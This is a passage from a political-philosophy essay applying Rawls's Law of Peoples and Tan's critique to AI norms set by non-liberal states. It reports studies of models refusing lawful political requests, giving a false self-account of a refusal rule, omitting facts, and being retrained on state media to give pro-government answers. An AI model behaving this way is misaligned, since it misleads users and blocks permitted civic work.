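Tan says that cosmopolitans are concerned not with making everyone think of themselves as free and equal, but with people who already do and whose own state obstructs them. As he reads Rawls, liberal peoples are not even allowed to side with these dissenters in a domestic dispute.

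Tan gives the example of a decent society in which women who want to question their subordinate political position may do so only through their representatives, such as male heads of household, religious leaders or tribal leaders. The women would have to rely on the people whose authority they dispute. In the thesis, Tan makes the same point about caste. A person who rejects her place in a caste system is unlikely to accept a rule that lets her complain only in the way her caste allows.

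Rawls's account partly answers Tan, because it gives dissenters the right to renew a protest and get a fuller reply. Its rules on who sits in the representative bodies also exclude the worst version of Tan's example, a council of only male heads of household.

Tan has to show more than that the woman must go through the hierarchy she opposes, because people in democracies also have to use procedures they reject. A Norwegian who thinks that only the educated should vote has to win an election in which everyone votes, and few would call this unfair to him. But he has a vote and can attack equal suffrage as bluntly as he likes, while she has no vote to set against the rulers' decision and has to keep her protest within the common good idea of justice. She could go on receiving fuller replies for years, all from officials who take for granted what she denies. Renewed protest does little for someone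 who thinks the principles are wrong, though it is useful to someone who thinks the rulers have misapplied their principles, like the reformers of women's rights in Rawls's story.

These dissenters also raise a problem for Rawls's claim that a hierarchical people can sincerely ask for equal treatment abroad. Tan answers that this depends on who speaks for the people. Members of the lower castes would probably oppose the established institutions if they had the power, and the delegates who ask for equal treatment tend to benefit from those institutions. In the 1993 lecture, Rawls also requires that a decent society be legitimate in the eyes of its own people. Tan points out that "people" cannot mean every member, since Rawls allows for dissent, so it must mean something like the society's collective way of life. A woman's rejection of that way of life would then not count against the society's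 legitimacy.

Nussbaum (2002), in *Women and the Law of Peoples*, strengthens this objection by arguing that Rawls would have us treat the same practices of the same group differently if the group were an independent nation rather than a state within one. For example, if a province of a liberal country reserved its high offices for men, the national courts would strike the rule down. If the province then became independent, reinstated the rule and met the criteria of decency, Rawls would require the country it left to recognise it as an equal. The women there would have the same complaint as before, but they could no longer take it to the national courts.

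Rawls says in §4.2 that no people has a right to independence at the expense of subjugating another, and he adds in a note that the American South had no right to secede in order to keep slavery. But he condemns that case because slavery violates human rights, and a rule that keeps women out of high office does not violate any right on his list. Stephen Macedo's defence of self-government explains why the rest of the country would stop being responsible for the province's schools and hospitals, but not why the women should lose their protection, unless they had a real part in choosing independence and the rules that followed.

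Nussbaum thinks Rawls gives no good reason to doubt that we can justify a much richer set of norms for every society. She also separates justifying a norm from implementing it, so she can say that the women are entitled to equal political rights and leave open what foreigners should do about it.

### Does an official doctrine require oppression?

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls claims that only the oppressive use of state power can keep a society united in affirming one comprehensive doctrine. He calls this the fact of oppression, and it seems to rule out decent peoples. A decent hierarchical people bases its idea of justice on such a doctrine, yet Rawls expects most of its members to support its institutions freely, even though they differ in religion and outlook. Maffettone attributes to Simon Caney (2002) and Blain Neufeld (2005) the objection that these claims conflict. If uniting a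 society under an official doctrine requires oppression, no society united in that way can be decent.

Maffettone replies that governments restrict differences all the time and that not every restriction is oppressive. To call one oppressive, we need a standard for how a state should use its power. He thinks the critics use a liberal standard, and so assume from the start that every society should be liberal. He adds that Rawls was describing life under free institutions, where people who can think, speak and organise freely develop deep and lasting disagreements. A state could end these disagreements only by violating the liberties that allowed them to develop. People who grew up under decent institutions would disagree too, but perhaps less deeply.

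The point about free institutions is hard to accept because Rawls illustrates the fact of oppression with the Inquisition, which suppressed heresy to preserve a shared Catholic faith in the Middle Ages. He can't have meant the fact of oppression to apply only to free societies. If people in Kazanistan disagree less deeply because they rarely hear the alternatives, the government deserves little credit for that. Tan suspects that a society where everyone is content with their station and nobody openly objects is a successful tyranny that has stunted opposition through indoctrination.

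The objection is still too strong. Rawls's claim is about keeping a whole society committed to one doctrine, which Kazanistan does not need to do. Its non-Muslims keep their own religions, and Rawls requires only judges and other officials to sincerely believe in the common good idea of justice. A government can favour an official religion for a long time without forcing anyone to believe in it, as England's does. Maffettone could also have offered Rawls's short list of human rights as a standard of oppression that is not specifically liberal. By that standard, the Inquisition was oppressive and Kazanistan is not.

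In 1998, Tan had concluded more narrowly from the fact of oppression that, unless a government crushes all opposition, some members of the society will disagree about its basic institutions, including the rules for expressing disagreement. This seems correct. A defender of Rawls can't treat these dissenters as rare exceptions that an idealised theory may ignore, because Rawls's own account of pluralism leads us to expect them.

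### Leaving the country

A liberal state also tolerates groups that frustrate some of their own members. According to Tan, this is easier to accept in a liberal society because members can leave the group and the state's general policies tend to make groups more liberal over time. For example, when children learn at school about their rights as citizens, some also take a more independent attitude towards their family or church. Rawls considers this side effect regrettable but unavoidable. Members who stay can also vote as citizens and so influence the laws that affect their group.

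People in a decent society have no global elections or schools to help them. The exchange of films, books, art and ideas is the only liberalising influence from outside that Tan can think of that Rawls would allow. They therefore depend much more on the right to emigrate, which Rawls guarantees, than church members depend on the right to leave their church.

Tan doubts that it can, partly because of what emigrants lose. Someone who leaves her country often leaves behind her language, family, friends and a familiar way of understanding the world. Rawls himself calls emigration "a grave step" in *Political Liberalism*. He concludes there that the right to emigrate is not enough to make people's acceptance of their government free, whereas liberty of conscience is enough to make their acceptance of a church's authority free.

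A dissenter who wants to leave also needs somewhere to go. Unlike someone who leaves a church but still has a country, she has no default community once she leaves Kazanistan, and Rawls grants peoples at least a qualified right to limit immigration. Tan wrote in 1998 that the right to emigrate is "a facile right" without a matching right to enter another country. Refugee law would not help her either, because the 1951 convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, and a decent society does not persecute its dissenters.

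Rawls answers this objection in a note to §9.2. He says that many rights depend on someone else's cooperation, such as the right to marry or to invite people to one's house. He also wants a people to assist its emigrants when this is feasible. The right to emigrate is worth having even without a guaranteed destination, since it stops a government from locking people in. But Rawls relies on emigration to make up for unequal religious liberty, whereas nobody offers the right to marry as a remedy for an injustice. Emigration is no remedy for the woman if no other people will admit her, even if her own government helps with the journey.

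Rawls's defenders could fix this part of the theory fairly easily by having liberal peoples agree to admit dissenters from decent ones. The number of dissenters might be manageable, because Rawls expects persecution, political oppression and starvation to disappear from a world of liberal and decent peoples, along with most of the pressure to migrate. Tan would object that giving dissenters refugee status implies that their own state treated them unjustly, which he thinks is inconsistent with Rawls's view of decent peoples. This objection seems mistaken, since liberal peoples could admit dissenters because of the injustice that Rawls concedes, without calling them victims of persecution. The hardship of leaving would be harder to reduce, and guaranteed entry abroad would not help people who want to stay and change their country.

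In 1998, Tan also concluded, more radically, that the fault lies in political liberalism's idea of toleration, not just in its application abroad. Even at home, he thinks, the right to leave and the influence of public policy only partly protect dissenters. He prefers comprehensive liberalism, the view that the state should protect individual autonomy in all areas of life, not only in politics. This makes his position more consistent but harder to accept. Someone who wants the state to leave the Catholic hierarchy alone can still agree that a country is different from a church, and Tan argued mostly on that basis in 2005. If he asks her to object to the Church's hierarchy as well, she may decide to tolerate both the Church and hierarchical countries.

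### Judging without invading

Tan thinks that Rawls's defenders worry too much about intervention, because judging a government does not commit anyone to acting on the judgement. He thinks liberal peoples should judge that a decent people falls short of justice and deny it good standing. Whether anyone may use force against it depends on the usual conditions for a just war, such as last resort, proper authorisation and proportionality. Tan expects that attempts to impose liberal rights by force would rarely meet these conditions. He also proposes requiring multilateral authorisation for any intervention.

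| Measure towards a decent people | Rawls | Tan |
|---|---|---|
| Military force to make it liberal | Ruled out | Rarely, if ever, justified |
| Criticism by liberal peoples | Allowed | Required, with reasons and good-faith replies |
| Subsidies for liberal reform | Governments should not offer them | Acceptable |
| Trade penalties | Ruled out as sanctions | Acceptable in some conditions |
| Equal good standing | Yes | No |

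Tan overstates how much he and Rawls differ on criticism of decent hierarchical peoples, because he writes as if Rawls left such criticism to private citizens. They disagree mainly over recognition and economic pressure.

Tan would keep the United Nations open to non-liberal governments for now, because governments need somewhere to talk to each other. But he thinks trading blocs and similar organisations could make membership conditional on liberal reforms, as the European Union does. He also takes up Pogge's suggestion that other countries need not recognise an authoritarian regime's right to borrow on global markets or to sell its country's resources. Tan does not discuss the Rawlsian AI scheme, but applied to it, his approach would presumably let Kazanistan take part in discussions of universal AI norms but deny it an equal voice in deciding them.

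Tan accepts that liberals may have to live with decent peoples for a long time, but he sees this as a concession to circumstances, not as part of an ideally just world. Someone who tolerates an injustice only because she cannot change it should be ready to act when she can. A liberal government that followed Tan might therefore do the same things today as one that followed Rawls, but act differently once Kazanistan became easier to influence.

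Tan's alternative rules out only military intervention. Rawls reasonably counts economic sanctions as forceful intervention too. If foreign banks stopped lending to Kazanistan and foreign companies stopped buying its oil, the non-Muslims would lose their jobs along with everyone else, despite having no part in the policy that caused it. Subsidies and conditional membership are milder, since Kazanistan could turn them down and be no worse off.

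Tan describes the denial of recognition as an incentive to reform, but he has little evidence that it works. His best example is the European Union, whose conditions apply to countries that have asked to join and expect large benefits from membership. Kazanistan's rulers might resent the denial instead of reforming. Tan admits that military action can strengthen a society's conservative factions, and economic pressure could plausibly do the same. His claim is about as uncertain as Rawls's claim that respect encourages reform.

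### Is Tan's position imperialist?

Tan replies that it is imperialist to impose principles on people who could reasonably reject them, but not to believe that a principle holds for everyone. Rawls believes that about his own eight principles. Tan says cosmopolitans offer arguments that appeal to other people's reason, not their fear. They also have to listen to the replies and revise their views in response to good ones, as liberals have done in response to communitarians, socialists and feminists. Criticism can go in both directions, and Tan wants the United Nations to be able to discuss the death penalty in the United States.

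Critics point to the long history of conquest in the name of universal values. One of Tan's examples, taken from the international lawyer Martti Koskenniemi, is the 1965 American intervention in the Dominican Republic. Tan answers that universal principles did not justify it, so it was wrong by the cosmopolitans' own standard, and that people can misuse any principle. This is true, but it matters how often a principle can be misused. Many more governments would lack good standing under Tan's standard than under Rawls's, and each would be a possible target for a powerful country looking for an excuse. Multilateral authorisation might prevent some wars, but Tan does not propose a similar check on trade penalties.

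Tan's defence of Rawls against a similar charge raises a further difficulty. In the nineteenth century, European states used their own "standard of civilization" to decide which countries belonged to the international legal community, and Rawls's category of outlaw states might look like a new version of this. Tan answers that Rawls does not judge outlaw states by a purely liberal standard, because decent peoples accept the same one. He can't say this about his own standard, which decent peoples do not accept. Instead he says that cosmopolitan principles rest on reasons that others "can come to share", and he admits that he has not proved this beyond dispute. Some nineteenth-century colonisers presumably believed the same about their principles. Tan does differ from them in being willing to be corrected, but this is a matter of how liberals behave, and people in Kazanistan would find it hard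 to see if the arguments came with a threat to cut off trade.

Tan's best reply is that the demand for liberal rights often comes from inside the society. If women in Kazanistan are already asking to hold high office, a foreign government that supports them is not importing the idea, and the rulers cannot dismiss it as foreign. Tan weakens this reply by allowing cosmopolitans to respond even where they see no dissent, because the government may have suppressed it. Liberal governments can reasonably investigate why nobody objects. But if they applied economic pressure before they knew the answer, they would be acting for people who had not asked for help and might not want it.

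## Whether dissent and exit survive when a people sets the norms of AI

Outsiders would find silence in Kazanistan even harder to interpret if people there formed their opinions with AI assistants whose norms the rulers had set. Besides the short list of human rights, Rawls protects individuals in two main ways: officials must hear and answer dissent, and members may emigrate. Rulers who control the assistants might weaken the first protection, because an assistant can affect which objections people raise. But AI might make emigration less important, because someone who dislikes the local assistant may be able to use a foreign one without leaving home.

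### Before an objection reaches the hierarchy

By the time consultation starts, a member of a group has already learned about a policy, decided that it is wrong and put her objection into words, and she may have looked for others who agree. An AI assistant can help or hinder her at each of these steps. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, including about politics, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

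Long before AI, governments used schools and newspapers to interfere with how people formed objections. But people notice when a newspaper closes, and their representatives can protest. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that researchers can find and count deleted posts, whereas only the person making a request sees an AI model refuse it. Restricting an assistant also affects tasks like drafting, translating and organising, which publication rules never covered. If an assistant in Kazanistan refused to help a woman with a complaint, neither she nor her representatives would know whether it had refused anyone else.

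She might also get a misleading explanation, as a test in the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) shows. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for protest flyers, satirical limericks and opinions about leaders and institutions in ten places. Claude Sonnet 4, from the American company Anthropic, refused four of five requests for a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey. In one refusal it stated that it could not target any political figure, "regardless of country", but it made the flyer all five times when the target was President Trump. The Board warns that a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable. Kazanistan's officials have to justify their decisions to anyone who asks, but this doesn't help someone who doesn't know that an official decision caused the refusal.

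An assistant could also come between citizens and officials. If a ministry used AI to sort complaints and draft replies, the system would influence which objections officials read. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reports that OpenAI was building a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), adapted to the country's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. The report doesn't suggest that this version would handle complaints. But in Kazanistan, a similarly adapted system that did handle them might summarise an objection to the constitution as a complaint about poor service. Rawls forbids officials to dismiss dissenters as unable to understand, and such a summary would have much the same effect without any official intending it.

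### What models refuse to do

Much of the evidence on government control of AI concerns China. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the rules that China issued in 2023, which ban content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release, and 238 services completed this filing in 2024. Kazanistan could adopt rules of the same form, perhaps with religious content in place of socialist values.

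Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, and the American ones 0% to 2.8%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models are unlikely to have been simply weaker or more cautious about everything. ChatGLM, the model with the 10% rate, came out before the rules took effect. This fits the idea that regulation causes refusals, but ChatGLM also has academic origins, and one model can't establish much. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

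Liu and colleagues ran a test of ten newer and older models that is more relevant to dissent. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity. The same request could be set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, with only the city names and the word for the government changed. The requests also varied in whether they supported or opposed the government, and in whether the user wanted to state an opinion or organise other people. The table shows how often the models refused requests in English. Open-weight models are those that anybody can download and run.

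| Models | About China | About a foreign democracy | About an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from Chinese developers | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four from American developers | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests for help with organising, compared with 32.6% of requests for help with stating an opinion. This held even for people who wanted to organise in support of the government. The Chinese model Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When the same request named Chinese cities instead, it refused and directed the user to official channels.

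Kazanistan might well want to draw a similar line, and Rawls's list of human rights seems to allow a norm against helping people organise outside their groups. But the Chinese models went further, refusing 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. They refused even though they could tell the difference. When the researchers asked the models to classify such requests, three of the four classified them as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time.

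One possible explanation is that developers expect heavier penalties for allowing too much than for allowing too little, although the experiment can't confirm this. If developers in Kazanistan reacted the same way, a norm against independent petitions could also block objections that officials have a duty to hear. Rulers who sincerely want to serve everyone's good would also lose information they need, since, as Liu and colleagues note, governments learn about grievances and failed policies from criticism.

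The researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese and found that the models evaded the request, hedged heavily or pointed to official channels in 23% of political answers, compared with 2% in English. They call the coding of these results preliminary. A referral to an official channel can help a dissenter in Kazanistan, who may not know which body speaks for her group, but it is useless if her complaint is about that body.

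Some models from non-authoritarian countries are also cautious about politics at home. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, an earlier comparison of models from several regions, attributes regional differences to training data, languages, and moderation policies that follow local norms or law.

 

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), an audit of how models answer questions about political figures, found that Chinese and Russian models most often refused to answer questions about figures from their own countries. A version of Google's Gemini with safety filters most often refused to answer questions about people from the United States and other developed countries. Some of these refusals may only mean that the model did not recognise the name.

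China and Russia may not meet Rawls's criteria of decency, so these audits show what a government can do with control over AI but don't show what a decent people would do. A decent people would have officials who must answer complaints about the norms themselves, which might keep the norms narrower. Reports about models built in the Gulf states deal mainly with who pays for them. The Technology Innovation Institute's *Why every Arab country is racing* describes the institute's own Falcon model, from Abu Dhabi, and the Saudi chatbot Humain Chat, which is backed by the country's sovereign wealth fund. A Saudi government agency began the Humain project, and Gizmodo's *Saudi AI Firm Launches Halal Chatbot* repeats Bloomberg's suggestion that the chatbot may comply with official censorship requests. That suspicion is reasonable, but information about investors doesn't show how often a chatbot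 refuses to answer.

### What models leave out

A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. Pan and Xu also looked for answers that left out the essential facts. Some disputed the question, such as a reply that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others avoided the point, for instance by praising the lawful management of the internet without mentioning censorship. One answer described the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

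The evidence on inaccurate answers is weaker than the evidence on refusals. Between 8% and 22% of the Chinese models' answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the other models, so the ranges overlap. Language models also invent facts when no government is involved, so the answer about Liu Xiaobo may be an ordinary mistake.

An AI model's omissions can affect subjects that have little to do with how a country chooses its rulers. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that when researchers asked the Chinese model DeepSeek about the government's past failings in public health, it recommended focusing on "positive achievements and continuous improvements". Kazanistan's officials would owe a reply to anyone who complained about a dangerous hospital. But patients who never heard about the danger would not know to complain, so the officials could truthfully say that they had answered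 every objection.

A government can influence a model's answers without giving its developer any orders. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace the influence of state-controlled media through models' training text. They matched 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, to material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. The matches made up only 1.64% of the collection's Chinese-language documents, but up to 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

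Waight and colleagues tested whether such material affects a model's answers by giving Llama 2, an open-weight American model, additional training on it. With as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons with the original in Chinese. This experiment is better evidence of a cause than the audits because the researchers changed the training themselves. It doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial model, which learns from far more text and goes through further training before release.

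People who speak a language with little text online may be especially exposed to state influence on AI models. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. If Kazanistan's minorities spoke small languages, the government could supply much of the text that models learn from in those languages. The consultation hierarchy is supposed to bring these groups' own views to the rulers, but the groups might increasingly repeat the rulers' views instead.

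When developers filter state media out of their training data, someone has to decide what counts as propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports filtering out Russian state propaganda and cites decisions by Latvia's media regulator to restrict websites linked to Russian state media. Kazanistan's rulers could ask why they may not filter out foreign criticism of Islam in the same way. A liberal can reply that Latvians can vote out the politicians responsible for their media law. That is a good reply about who has the right to decide, but users in both countries would still depend on a model with gaps they can't easily see.

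### Talking people out of an objection

An assistant could also argue with a dissenter until she changed her mind. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in four experimental studies covering 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, people in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a policy, chatted with a persuader and rated it again. AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

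AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could rarely tell them apart.

Rawls requires the officials of a decent people to answer dissent. Suppose officials in Kazanistan, his imagined example of such a people, replied to a dissenter using an AI system that produced dozens of claims in a few minutes. She might give up because the claims persuaded her, or because she couldn't check them fast enough to explain what was wrong with them, which she must do to get a fuller reply. If the claims were true and relevant, the officials would have done what Rawls asks, perhaps better than a tired clerk could. If many were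 false, the officials would not have given her a real reply. In both cases, the record would show that they replied and she stopped objecting.

But when the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants were also online volunteers who discussed policies, not their religion or their place in society, and people may be harder to persuade on those subjects. One conversation with an assistant would probably not remove a settled objection to Kazanistan's rule on high office. An assistant that someone consults every day for years might have more influence, but the experiments did not test that.

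The same ability could help dissenters. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap, persuasive AI might help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. In Kazanistan, a woman with little schooling could ask an assistant to put her complaint in the terms of the common good idea of justice, which officials have to take seriously. Rawls's procedure favours people who can already argue in those terms, so an assistant could make consultation fairer than he assumed. That would depend on local norms, however. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that whoever builds and controls the models can decide which positions they will generate arguments for, and in Kazanistan the rulers would have a large part in that decision.

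### Changing models instead of countries

Tan objects to relying on emigration mainly because a dissenter has to leave her home and find a country that will admit her. Neither problem arises in switching AI models. Someone who distrusts the local assistant can open a foreign one in a few minutes, keep her job and family, and go back the next day. In this respect, individuals could lose much less from local AI norms than from a decent people's other laws.

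But governments can block foreign models. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, as Pan and Xu note. Authoritarian governments have stepped up efforts to cut people off from the global internet, according to the research organisation Freedom House's survey for 2026, summarised in Voice of America's *Freedom House*. In Russia, a February 2026 law lets the security service order providers to disconnect users. A nationwide shutdown in Iran lasted about 88 days, according to Bianet's article on the same survey, *Türkiye internet özgürlüğünde Avrupa'nın son sırasında*. A person who had already downloaded an open-weight model could presumably keep using it during a shutdown, but few people have the equipment to run a good one.

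Rawls's list of human rights offers little protection here, because it contains no right to receive information. Kazanistan could block every foreign model and still count as a decent people, unless the ban left its members without sufficient liberty of conscience. They could still emigrate, but they would lose the easier form of exit, which is to use a foreign model.

The UAE's plans for ChatGPT are more permissive. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* repeats a source's statement that the government's version should "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". The public would still have the standard version, changed only where Emirati law restricts content, and users would learn when a request ran into a legal limit. The government has a strong position in the project because the president's brother leads G42, OpenAI's partner, according to The Decoder's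 *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*. Even so, a user who saw such a notice would know the law was responsible and could look elsewhere or complain. Local adaptation can also be fairly harmless. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* describes a version for students in Estonia that follows the national curriculum.

A foreign model also has to be different enough to be worth switching to. The Oversight Board sent its requests from Australia, in English, mostly to models from American companies. On average the models refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about countries that rarely punish criticism of their leaders, and 34% of those about countries that do punish it, including Saudi Arabia, Thailand and China. The Associated Press' *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026) gives the example of a demonstrator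 in Brisbane who can't get help with material about events in Saudi Arabia. One refusal to criticise Thailand's king mentioned the country's law against insulting the monarchy, which doesn't apply in Australia.

The Board could not tell whether training data, deliberate restrictions or something else caused the difference. Refusal rates also varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of these requests about the permissive countries and 59% about the restrictive ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%, and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none. So someone who could try several models would probably find one that helped. The Board tested the underlying models, not the apps people normally use, so a user in Riyadh might get different results.

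Language also limits exit. Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which language each came from, and rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the national language were more favourable to the government where the media were less free. The second result is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if state media affect training.

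Models that search the web have a similar problem. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026), a comparison of seven AI systems across 77 countries, found no general preference for state media after adjusting for each outlet's readership. But when people asked in their national language and the system cited outlets from their own country, state-controlled outlets received 1.65 times as many citations as commercial outlets with the same share of readers. Someone in Kazanistan who reads English could avoid part of this influence by asking in English, while a neighbour who speaks only the national language could get an answer closer to the government's view from the same foreign model.

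People also have to suspect that something is missing before they look for it elsewhere. Emigrants usually know what they are leaving, but a user who gets a smooth, incomplete answer has no particular reason to try another model. The option to change models therefore helps people least when the assistant has kept them from having doubts.

Whether individuals lose more or less than Rawls assumed seems to depend mainly on their access to foreign models. If they can use several and learn when a legal restriction affects an answer, local control of AI norms harms them less than most of what Rawls already allows a decent people to do to them. They lose more if the government blocks foreign models, because the duty to answer dissent doesn't help when nobody has formed an objection.

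### Which users the duty to answer dissent protects

Of the three users in the earlier example, the duty best protects the non-Muslim woman who wants to challenge the rule on high office. She has a complaint about government policy and a body that can take it to the rulers. If the assistant refused to help her and she knew that the government had ordered the refusal, that body could demand an explanation. A foreign model could help her write a better objection, but only Kazanistan's officials can change the rule, so she would still need them to listen.

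The woman who wants to petition the government directly gets much less from it, because it works through the body she thinks ignores her. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the Chinese models were especially likely to refuse requests like hers. A foreign assistant could write her petition in a minute, but the government could still refuse to accept it.

The Muslim who asks for arguments against Islam isn't protesting against a policy, so the duty gives him no claim to an answer. He could object to the norm that blocks the arguments, but he would have to go through a body that represents Muslims, and doing so might reveal doubts he would rather keep private. Changing models suits him better than it suits either of the women, because he only needs his government to leave him alone while he reads. A ban on foreign models would therefore hurt him most, and he would find it hardest to protest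 against.

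## Which states would qualify, who would decide, and what developers may refuse

Kazanistan is an imaginary country that Rawls defined as decent. To put the Rawlsian AI scheme into practice, someone would have to decide which real governments get an equal voice in universal AI norms. AI developers would also have to decide which local norms they are willing to carry out.

Rawls names no existing state as a decent hierarchical people. He writes in §9.3 that neither decent hierarchical peoples nor reasonably just democracies exist if we set the standards very high. Some democracies come closer than others, but he finds the case of decent peoples "even less clear". He thinks a decent government is viable provided its rulers do not become corrupt by favouring the rich or enjoying power for its own sake. Unlike voters in a democracy, the members of Kazanistan, his imagined decent people, cannot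 remove rulers who do.

### Do non-democracies protect even the short list?

Rawls accepts that if hierarchical regimes nearly always violated human rights, that would make the case for liberal democracy. Statistical research gives his critics some support. Christian Davenport and David Armstrong (2004), in *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights*, compared countries between 1976 and 1996. They found that repression, measured by abuses such as torture, killings and political imprisonment, fell as democracy increased, but only above a certain level of democracy. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2005), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, found that competition between parties mattered most for people's physical safety, and that steps towards democracy did little to improve it if they stopped short of full democracy.

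A consultation hierarchy looks like one of these partial steps, because it obliges the rulers to listen but gives people no rival party to vote for. If the threshold is real, consultation alone is unlikely to prevent torture or arbitrary arrest.

However, neither study measured consultation of the kind Rawls describes, and an average cannot rule out exceptions. Rawls needs only a few hierarchical regimes that respect human rights. Regimes that violate them are not counterexamples, because his definition of decency already excludes them. The evidence therefore suggests that decent hierarchical peoples are rare or unstable, not that they are impossible.

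The right to subsistence is a more mixed case. Some non-democracies, including rich Gulf monarchies, feed and house their citizens well. But the economist Amartya Sen, whose work on famine Rawls cites, argued that functioning democracies with a free press do not have famines, because their rulers must face voters and newspapers. If Sen is right, freedom of expression and elections help protect a right on Rawls's list, although neither is on the list. Kazanistan's officials would hear about hunger through the consultation hierarchy, but it is harder to say whether they would act as quickly as a government that feared losing office.

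Rawls makes a similar connection in the Introduction, where he names population pressure as a cause of migration and the subjection of women as one cause of that pressure. He expects the problem can be solved once women have education and "equal political participation with men". His solution therefore relies on equal political participation, which he does not require decent peoples to give women.

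### Tan's candidates

In a footnote to his 2005 article, Tan says that no real country will qualify as decent, because Rawls's categories are ideal types. But he says the constitutions of Tunisia, Jordan, Singapore, Malaysia, Kuwait and possibly Saudi Arabia come close.

A constitution is weak evidence of how a government behaves, as Tunisia shows. In 2005, Tunisia's constitution promised a range of rights while President Ben Ali's police tortured and jailed his opponents. A revolution removed him in 2011, and the country adopted a democratic constitution in 2014. In 2021 President Kais Saied suspended parliament, and a new constitution the following year greatly increased his powers. Within two decades Tunisia went from a doubtful candidate for decency to a democracy and then partly back, so anyone who certified it at one point would soon have had to reassess it.

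Kuwait probably came closer to Rawls's description in 2005. It had a hereditary ruler and an elected parliament that could question ministers and force them out, which is more than Kazanistan's assemblies can do. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Without a parliament or an equivalent body, Kuwait looks more like a benevolent absolutism. Even a benevolent absolutism must have a good record on human rights, but Kuwait has a large population of stateless residents, the Bidoon, who have long struggled to get documents and public services.

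Saudi Arabia has a Consultative Council, whose members the king appoints. Rawls warns in note 12 to §9.1 that not all consultation is the kind he has in mind. In discussions of Islamic political institutions, he says, consultation is often meant to let the caliph obtain a commitment of loyalty or find out how strong the opposition is. The remark is sweeping about Islamic politics, but the distinction is useful for any government. An assessor would want to know whether officials answer objections on their merits and whether they punish people who keep objecting. Saudi courts have imposed long prison sentences for critical posts on social media, which makes it hard to see the council as part of a decent consultation hierarchy.

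Saudi Arabia has also not allowed non-Muslims to worship in public, whereas Rawls requires that every religion have the conditions for practising in peace and without fear. A government that fails this test isn't a benevolent absolutism either, and may belong with the outlaw states, which Rawls says other peoples do not tolerate. Tan suggests that the situation of women in Saudi Arabia illustrates his objection that dissenters can complain only through the hierarchy they oppose. Oddly, his article also presents the country as a possible near-example of decency, probably because he was comparing constitutions rather than records.

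Singapore is the most plausible of these candidates, but it hardly resembles Kazanistan. Its citizens elect their parliament by universal suffrage, although the same party has governed since 1959. In many constituencies, parties must field teams that include a member of an ethnic minority, which gives groups some of the representation that Rawls describes. The government can detain people without trial and bans the Jehovah's Witnesses, so its record on Rawls's short list of human rights is good but imperfect. Singapore might be one of the other decent peoples that Rawls leaves undescribed, or one of the less liberal democracies. Either way, its people vote as individuals, so we can learn little about hierarchies from its success.

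The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is not on Tan's list, but it matters here because OpenAI has reportedly been adapting ChatGPT for its government. The UAE's national council is advisory, and the rulers of the seven emirates appoint half its members. In a note to the Introduction, Rawls says a decent society's citizens have a right to "a substantial role" in political decisions, for instance through associations and groups. An advisory council might give citizens such a role if the rulers regularly changed their plans in response to its advice. If the rulers merely hear the advice, the UAE could at most qualify as a benevolent absolutism.

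These classifications are rough, and people who know the countries better may dispute them. If most of the plausible candidates are benevolent absolutisms at best, the Rawlsian AI scheme would let many governments set local norms without facing sanctions, as long as they honoured human rights, but it would give hardly any non-liberal government an equal voice in universal norms.

### Populations that are not peoples

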